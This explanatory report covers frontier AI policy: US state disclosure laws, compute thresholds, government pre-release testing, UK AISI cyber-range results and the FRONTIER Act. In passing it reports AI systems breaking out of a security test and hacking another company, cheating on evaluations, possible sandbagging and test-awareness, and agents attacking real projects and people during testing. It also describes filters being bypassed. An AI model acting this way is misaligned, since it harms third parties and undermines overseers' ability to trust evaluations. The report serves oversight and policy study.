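# Government policy on advanced AI: testing, powers to halt deployment, limits on autonomous weapons, and sharing the gains

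## What these policies try to do, and the terms they use

Policy on advanced artificial intelligence covers the laws, bills and government practices that deal with the most capable AI systems and the few companies that build them. Governments are weighing compulsory testing by someone other than the developer, legal power to stop a dangerous release, limits on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), and taxes or public shareholdings that would give citizens part of AI's profits. Most of the proposals are American because most of the companies are American. American states have so far enacted more modest laws, which require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

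### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The testing and safety rules apply to frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses the term for the most capable foundation models. A foundation model is a general-purpose system that is expensive to train and that people can build many different products on.

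Legislators have mostly settled on training compute as the threshold for regulation because it is easier to measure than capability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California, New York and Illinois each set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations and count later rounds of training towards the total. The heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

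The three states also share, almost word for word, a definition of catastrophic risk. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California statute, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of three forms:

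- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form and falls in a company's share price. It also excludes discrimination and mass manipulation. European law covers more of these harms, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

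Newer proposals tend to name four risks. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, lists them as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he is an interested party. The cyber risk is the most concrete. According to CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own across major operating systems. The biological worry is that a model could supply expertise that would-be attackers now lack. Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's wishes and evades attempts to correct it. Automated AI research means that models do the work of building better models, which may bring on the other three risks faster than anyone can prepare for them.

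### Disclosure, testing, audit and licensing

Proposals to address these risks combine four instruments, which are easy to confuse. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish information or send it to the government. Testing means running the model to measure what it can do. An audit checks whether the company followed the law or its own policy. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it.

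| | Before training | Before release | After release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework | Publish a report on the model | Report incidents |
| Testing | No finished model to test | Measure dangerous capabilities | Retest after changes or new discoveries |
| Audit | Check plans and security | Check that the company followed its procedures | Check compliance, usually yearly |
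| Licensing | Permission to train | Permission to release | Suspend or revoke permission |

The distinction between a test and an audit matters most in practice, because a company that followed every written procedure can pass an audit even if its model is dangerous. Legislators do not always distinguish the two terms. In a committee analysis of a 2026 bill, the California State Assembly used "covered audit" for both a check of compliance with state law and an assessment against a safety standard.

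Release is also a less clear boundary than the table implies. The state laws treat a model as deployed once a third party can use it, but a developer may use the same model internally months earlier. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), withdrawing permission achieves little because nobody can recall the copies.

Licensing is the strongest of the four and now has the least support. CSIS notes that OpenAI advocated it for powerful models in 2023. The states that have since legislated chose disclosure requirements, which are less strict.

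### The three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the only one of the three in force as of early December 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | Illinois, SB 315 |
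| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final text March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
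| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Each has the same core requirements. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it looks for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report certain incidents, including deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

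Much of this was existing practice. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the company's California filing as largely an evolution of practices it had followed for years, and argues that the law's value lies in preventing companies from quietly abandoning them. If that is right, the law places little burden on the leading companies and changes little about what they do today. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois act. It also notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer.

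None of the three laws gives officials a general power to block a release. A developer may publish its report on the day the model comes out, and the penalty for breaking the rules is a fine. The New York and Illinois laws come closest in wording, since they bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement is a registration that lists names, addresses, owners and contact details. The penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, for a company with revenue above $500 million.

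The Illinois audit does not come with a power to halt deployment either. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, described it in July as the only compulsory third-party audit in American AI law. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied, and the company publishes a redacted version.

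The one indirect constraint is that a large developer can be penalized in all three states for breaking its own framework. A company would be in violation if it promised not to release a model above a certain level of risk and then released one. But it could rewrite the promise before the release, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Later changes have not added a blocking power. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, says the March amendment brought New York's text closer to California's. California passed SB 813 in September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent assessments of AI systems. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors.

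Earlier proposals were stronger. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE required outside evaluation at some stage, but legislators removed the requirement from the final versions, according to CSIS.

Preemption means that a US federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Trump administration wants Congress to pass a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws.

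### A worked example of a compute threshold

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying three numbers: six, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). The six is a count of operations. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training procedure works out the correction. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about

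6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nine times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a tenth short of the 10^26 that the American states use. Training on 17 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^26 and make the model a frontier model under the state laws. Later fine-tuning that used a little over 10^25 operations would have the same result. Many models are sparse, meaning that only some of their parameters are active for any given token. If a tenth are active, the same trillion-parameter model needs only about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

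The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough proxy for how dangerous the model is. Bommasani and colleagues argue that compute is still practical to use because fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before training starts, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. A threshold based on test results would track danger better, but those results are available only once the model exists, which is too late to trigger any duty about how to train it.

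Training-compute thresholds have equally clear weaknesses. Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Companies have also shifted computing power from training to use, so that models can work longer on each question. Training compute does not measure this, or how widely people use a model and for what. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold could come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reach worrying capabilities through efficient training. On the first concern, Mondaq's July 2026 article put the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at a handful, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

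Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best, if at all, as an easy first filter for picking out developers who deserve a closer look. California's legislators seem to have been aware of the problem. SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

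### Acting too early or too late

A threshold that becomes outdated is a small example of the Collingridge dilemma. The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change.

Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first asked only for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company expected serious risks but didn't know what form they would take or how best to test for them, and detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Some evidence supports him. The 10^26 figure comes from a 2023 executive order that has since been rescinded. The definition of catastrophic risk that California adopted in September 2025 does not mention automated AI research, which Amodei included in his list nine months later.

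Waiting is also risky. Congress can take years to pass a law, and a rule passed after a mass-casualty attack has failed at its main purpose. Bommasani and colleagues add that early choices tend to become hard to change, as they did with the design of the internet, and that legislators can reasonably act on modelling, history and adversarial testing without waiting for harm to occur.

The usual compromise is to collect evidence through disclosure now and write binding rules when the risks are clearer. Amodei argues that they are now clear enough, and that frontier models should face compulsory tests and a possible block on release, much as aircraft do. His company would have to obey such rules, though it could also gain from them if smaller rivals found them harder to afford. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours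 free markets, instead defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The choice between these approaches depends a good deal on whether anyone can yet set a sound pass mark. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues still treated it as an open question which risk evaluations can be trusted. The answer may well differ by risk, since it is easier to count the software flaws a model finds than to measure its disposition to escape control.

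Proposals to share AI's profits come up in the same debates because a model could pass every safety test and still put large numbers of people out of work. Amodei argues that if AI does most cognitive tasks far better than people, the economy could grow very fast while demand for human labour falls, and the gains would go mainly to those who own the systems. Governments have usually had to choose between more redistribution and more growth. In that scenario, growth would be plentiful and the hard part would be sharing the gains, so he discusses wage insurance, a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, and investment accounts for every citizen. He presents lasting job loss as a real possibility, not a certainty. He also thinks that worry about the economy is already shaping politics and that much of the public hostility to data centres is an outlet for it.

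## Testing by government before release: the US voluntary scheme and the bill to make it mandatory

None of the three state laws requires a developer to give its model to the government for testing. In the United States and Britain, two public bodies test models by agreement with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, was called the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside Britain's science and technology ministry, dates from 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025. The UK government (2025) calls its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body.

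### How a government test works

1. The developer and the testing body sign an agreement. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. All of them are voluntary.
2. The developer opens the model to the testers for a limited time before release. It may give them more than the public will get, for instance a version with the safeguards switched off.
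3. The testers measure what the model can do. The simplest tests are sets of questions that software marks automatically. Harder ones set the model to work on its own, over many steps, inside a simulated company network called a cyber range. Testers also try to get round the model's safeguards.
4. The testers report to the developer and sometimes publish. CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and posted accounts of both tests.
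5. The developer decides what to do about the findings.

An adverse result has no legal effect, so the developer can fix the flaw, limit who gets the model, delay the release or go ahead anyway. Hatheway argues that review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. She adds that CAISI concentrates on national security risks and describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government, which is quite different from being an independent evaluator.

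The argument for the voluntary system is that companies do act on bad results. In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, Astra 6.1, after its own tests showed it fell short of the company's safety standards, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. But the example also supports the critics, because no law required the cancellation and the public was relying on one company's judgment. Hatheway made the same complaint in May about Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos.

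### The June order and the September accord

President Trump signed the White House's executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, days after the White House postponed a nearly identical draft (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order sets up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses this process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days.

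The 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a release that may happen well before the public launch. The order sets 30 days as a maximum and sets no minimum. It also states that its testing section does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance.

This threshold depends on what a model can do, so it avoids the main weakness of counting training compute. But it covers only cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall outside it. The order doesn't mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and the Commerce Department is one of several offices they must consult.

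Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. On 4 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to complain of opaque standards and unpredictable oversight (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Keeping the tests themselves secret can be justified, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on a published test. That reason doesn't apply to the scheme's rules, and outsiders who can't see the rules can't tell whether the government treats rival companies alike. Companies also had some reason to doubt that the scheme was voluntary, since ten days after the order the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models.

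In September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord left room for later regulation but mostly covered steps the companies would take themselves, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. This is a weaker check than the Illinois audit because the company chooses the auditor and nobody can enforce its promise.

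Trump gave economic and strategic reasons for going no further. According to AP's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), he promised never to "stifle" a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and described a race with China that can have only one winner.

### The bill that Senator Cruz blocked

Trump made those remarks on 29 September, the day he hosted AI executives for lunch at the White House. The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He had introduced it with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and require developers to give the government access to a model 45 days before release.

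Warner sought unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). His objection is weak evidence of how a vote would have gone.

An earlier Warner bill, the Secure AI Development Act (S.5061), was tougher in some ways. The law firm King & Spalding notes that it would give the NSA access at least 21 days before a model entered commerce. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would also have to hand over the model's weights and would be fined at least $100,000 for each day a model stayed available in breach of the rules. The minimum fine is a hundred times New York's daily penalty for operating without a disclosure statement.

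Warner gave his reasons in a Reuters interview, *'I'm not a doomer'*, two weeks before the blocked vote. He dismissed talk of human extinction as "over the top" but worried that swarms of AI agents could take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. In July an OpenAI agent had broken out of a security test and hacked another company. Warner objects to a rival bipartisan bill, backed by Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, because much of it deals with disclosing incidents after they happen. He suggested British protocols as a template, but UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, so a compulsory 45-day window would go further than the British model.

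Republican objections concern the role of government and competition with China. Representative Roger Williams told Reuters the private sector should first see how it can compete and grow. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to "hyper-regulate". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that he promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

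The China argument can be roughly quantified. In July UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. A 45-day wait would use up between a fifth and a little over a third of that lead if the developer did nothing else in the meantime. The loss would be smaller in practice, because the developer would keep training its next model, using the finished one internally and running its own tests. The wait would mainly affect sales and customers, who would get the model later.

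Warner said he would keep pushing the bill. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and AP reports that the leading proposals include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models. Lawmakers still disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. A draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would override them. In exchange, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

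### OpenAI's version of a compulsory test

OpenAI, a developer, has also proposed compulsory government testing. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, is a blueprint for a federal law. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed it clause by clause in a markup of the same title (2026). Under the blueprint, Congress would first give CAISI a statutory basis, money and staff. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response.

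CAISI could not block a release, however. If it missed a deadline set by law for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that developers should stay responsible for their own decisions, and that several sources of expertise are better than one gatekeeper.

Khan accepts that there is value in not putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. But she objects that the test is weakest when CAISI is busiest, because the company can release the model if CAISI misses its deadline. Publishing the findings and leaving the company liable for damage may be enough for most harms, but they do little about a catastrophe, which a lawsuit can't undo. She suggests giving CAISI a short extension when it misses a deadline. That seems a clear improvement, and it would be a small burden on developers if CAISI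 had enough staff.

She also worries about the order of events. Congress could override state laws on frontier safety in a day, as the blueprint proposes, but working out how to measure loss of control, or how far AI has begun to improve itself, will take years. If the override came first, California's law would lapse before anything had replaced it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the override, because it would then answer to a single set of rules that included no power to block a release.

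| | Access before release | Who gets access | Compulsory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June executive order | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal government; the NSA decides which models count | No |
| Secure AI Development Act | At least 21 days | NSA | Yes |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | 45 days | Federal government, with a new AI Safety Board | Yes |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A period that Congress would set | CAISI | Yes, unless CAISI misses the deadline |

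### What UK AISI found in December 2026

Britain provides the best recent example of what a government test can find. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. UK AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

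Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. It has three separately administered zones, for corporate work, management and research. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and each machine runs software that looks for attacks. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike earlier ranges, this one had no route planted by the testers. The model started with no login, on a separate computer connected to the network. Its goal was to recover the scrambled form of the research zone's main administrator password, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

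| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models were given only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

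Several conditions limit what follows from this. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

- OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were off.
- No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.
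- A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the step of breaking in from outside.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies with 95% confidence that it would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve attacked the same one with the same router error.

The absence of defenders is probably the most important limit. A competent security team would have a good deal of time to notice fifteen hours of activity. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, gives some reason to think that defenders would matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the firm's individual network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on avoiding detection, up from 51%. Irregular also concluded that the model could not yet successfully attack fully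 hardened targets.

That conclusion seems to conflict with UK AISI's result for the same model. The two testers used different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed definition, which is a practical problem for anyone writing a pass mark into law. OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk as "Critical" if, among other things, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. By that definition, Zero Energy looks like evidence that the Astra models qualify, but GPT-6 Astra would not have qualified on Irregular's targets.

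Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. He expected open-weight models of similar ability during 2027, and advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. Government testing can give defenders this kind of warning while they still have time to patch their systems, even if the government has no power over the developer.

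### Can anyone rely on the results?

A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would write CAISI into law, and Khan estimates that it implies funding of about $100 million a year. She argues that computing power for tests is fairly cheap, and that the hard parts are paying experts whom AI companies also want and building computer systems cleared for classified work. British figures support this. All the successful runs on the Zero Energy range come to less than $7,000 at median cost, while designing the range took five months. The first models to beat the range did so on every attempt, so a testing body has to keep paying for new tests.

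Special hiring rules would let CAISI recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap. Most people with the right skills have worked at the companies they would be testing, so Khan wants recusal rules and cooling-off periods. She also points out that the United States has only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess that many directly, without a new industry of private assessors.

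Thirty days is enough time to run an existing test. Twelve runs of median length by GPT-6.2 Astra would take about eight days in sequence, or less than a day in parallel. Thirty days is not enough to invent a test for an unexpected ability, and it may be barely enough to check that a fix works.

A hurried test also tends to make a model look weaker than it is. UK AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, and the fastest used about 22 million if token use is proportional to cost. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would probably have recorded no successes and reported that the network was safe.

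A voluntary scheme also lets the developer decide what the testers see. UK AISI got versions of the Astra models without cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure ability but doesn't show how dangerous the public version is. Safeguards lower the risk, but UK AISI reported in February 2026 that an automated attack could get past those of the best-defended systems. Independent groups are worse off than governments. Hatheway writes that groups without a relationship with a developer often can't get full access, and that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, receives computing credits from the companies it works with.

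Warner's earlier bill would require developers to hand over a model's weights, so testers could examine or retrain the model without asking permission. This would create a second copy of a very valuable file, in a place that foreign intelligence services would certainly try to reach. Industry groups object to much milder demands. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audit and data-sharing rules in the House draft could put trade secrets at risk, ArcaMax reported.

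It is hardest to know whether a model behaves in a test as it would outside one. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. In July, the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that can tell it is being tested might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has tried ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

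These problems affect some results more than others. A model can't fake the theft of a password it had no way of knowing, although testers still have to check how it got the password, as the router error shows. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill, run out of computing time or held back. Tests of disposition provide even weaker evidence. When UK AISI replayed a scenario in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less often and were more likely to say that they were being tested. The change may reflect better behaviour or just a greater ability to spot tests. A bad result is therefore a fairly good reason to delay a release, but there are poor grounds for certifying a model as safe because its results were clean.

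Testers can respond by making tests more realistic and by reading the full record of what a model did, which UK AISI now does with purpose-built software. But realistic tests can be dangerous. The attack by Mythos 5 happened during a routine comparison of two ranges, when UK AISI ran seven models 122 times with a live internet connection. Agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened its security, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

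## The FRONTIER Act: licensed private verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would leave most model checking to private firms licensed by the Commerce Department, whereas Senator Warner's bills would send new models to government testers. The act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split up the draft because, as one bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees.

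### Three tiers of developer

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as the states, 10^26 operations, and then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending. A company has to meet both tests to enter a higher tier. The amounts cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
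| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue over 36 months | Any | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties added at this tier | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; report on risks from internal use, by default every three months; register | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

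Most of the duties in the first two tiers resemble those in the state laws. But the states let each company decide what its safety framework contains, within broad headings, whereas the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements by regulation. Penalties would also be heavier. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so publishing a framework a month late could cost a company $30 million.

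The revenue test for the middle tier averages about $17 million a year, far below the $500 million that the states use. The Act would therefore reach companies that spend heavily on research and sell little. A company that spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing would still fall outside both higher tiers, because it would fail the revenue test for each. It would have to publish a report on each model it released, but would only have to report incidents for models it kept for itself. The emergency power would still apply to it, since that power covers frontier developers of any size.

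The department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This is a strange choice because algorithms keep improving. If a dangerous model fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### How the private verifiers would work

The Act calls its licensed verifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs). The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while an IVO would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. None of the three state laws requires anyone outside the company to make that judgment.

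A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would update them, how it would recommend repairs, and who would do the work. To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The bill doesn't prescribe specific tests or even require the IVO to run the model itself, so what an assessment involves would depend largely on the plans and on the department's minimum standards.

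Once hired, the IVO could ask for access to unredacted documents, records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the text first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would address any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion of that plan. A redacted version of the report would become public within 30 days. If the IVO later learned something that undermined an earlier finding, it would have seven days to file a supplement.

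A developer does not have to wait for the IVO before releasing a new model. The next regular report might be six months away, although the government can demand an extra assessment at any time.

A developer has to answer the IVO's recommendations, but section 5 of the bill, which governs IVOs, doesn't oblige it to follow them. As the bill is written, a company could reply that it disagrees, publish the IVO's criticism and carry on, unless the danger became serious enough for an emergency order. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap, because the licensing rules must include provisions on when corrective action is mandatory.

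The bill has no clause on IVO fees, but a developer must "retain" an IVO, which presumably means choosing and paying it. The bill bars financial ties and result-dependent fees for the yearly audit, but leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to regulation. Those regulations would matter a great deal because the market would be tiny. If about five companies reach the top tier, an IVO that offends one client risks losing a fifth of all possible business. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an article in an accounting magazine, Jim Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events.

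The main sanction against a careless IVO is loss of its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives IVOs a good reason to put their doubts in writing. Victims of a disaster, however, could sue the IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Even if the IVO had lied, a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack that injured nobody could not sue it.

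Immunity may be necessary to get any firm to take the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt it. But immunity also removes the pressure that insurers and courts put on most other professional inspectors, so the quality of the system depends on one official's willingness to revoke licences.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO must decide whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

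Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits but might contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people. At $13 million per life, close to the figure American transport regulators use, the deaths would count as a $130 billion loss. The benefits outweigh the expected loss as long as the chance of the attack is below 50/130, or about 38%. The model would therefore pass even with a one-in-three chance of 10,000 deaths, which few people would call acceptable.

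The standard becomes stricter as the possible disaster grows. If the disaster would kill a million people instead of 10,000, the limit falls to about 0.4%. The definition doesn't specify how to compare benefits with risks, so an IVO could also give extra weight to very bad outcomes. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

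The test also compares the model's total benefits with its total risks, instead of weighing the value of each additional safeguard. If the attack has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is $13 billion. A $100 million filter that halved this loss would prevent $6.5 billion in expected harm. But the model's benefits already exceed its risks without the filter, so the standard, read literally, doesn't require it.

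One argument for the standard is that any rule for powerful technology has to tolerate some risk, and a rule that ignored benefits might keep useful medical or security tools off the market. A fixed cap, such as a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, would look stricter but would need the same probability estimates, which hardly exist yet. The British tests of the Astra models showed what the models could do to one network, but that doesn't establish the annual probability of a billion-dollar attack. The developer will probably supply the estimates of benefits, and it has an interest in making them large.

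### One model through the emergency power

Suppose a top-tier company has released a model with a filter meant to block help with biological weapons. The company's IVO finds an easy way round the filter, and the model then gives useful advice that isn't publicly available. The IVO concludes that the safeguards fall short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours.

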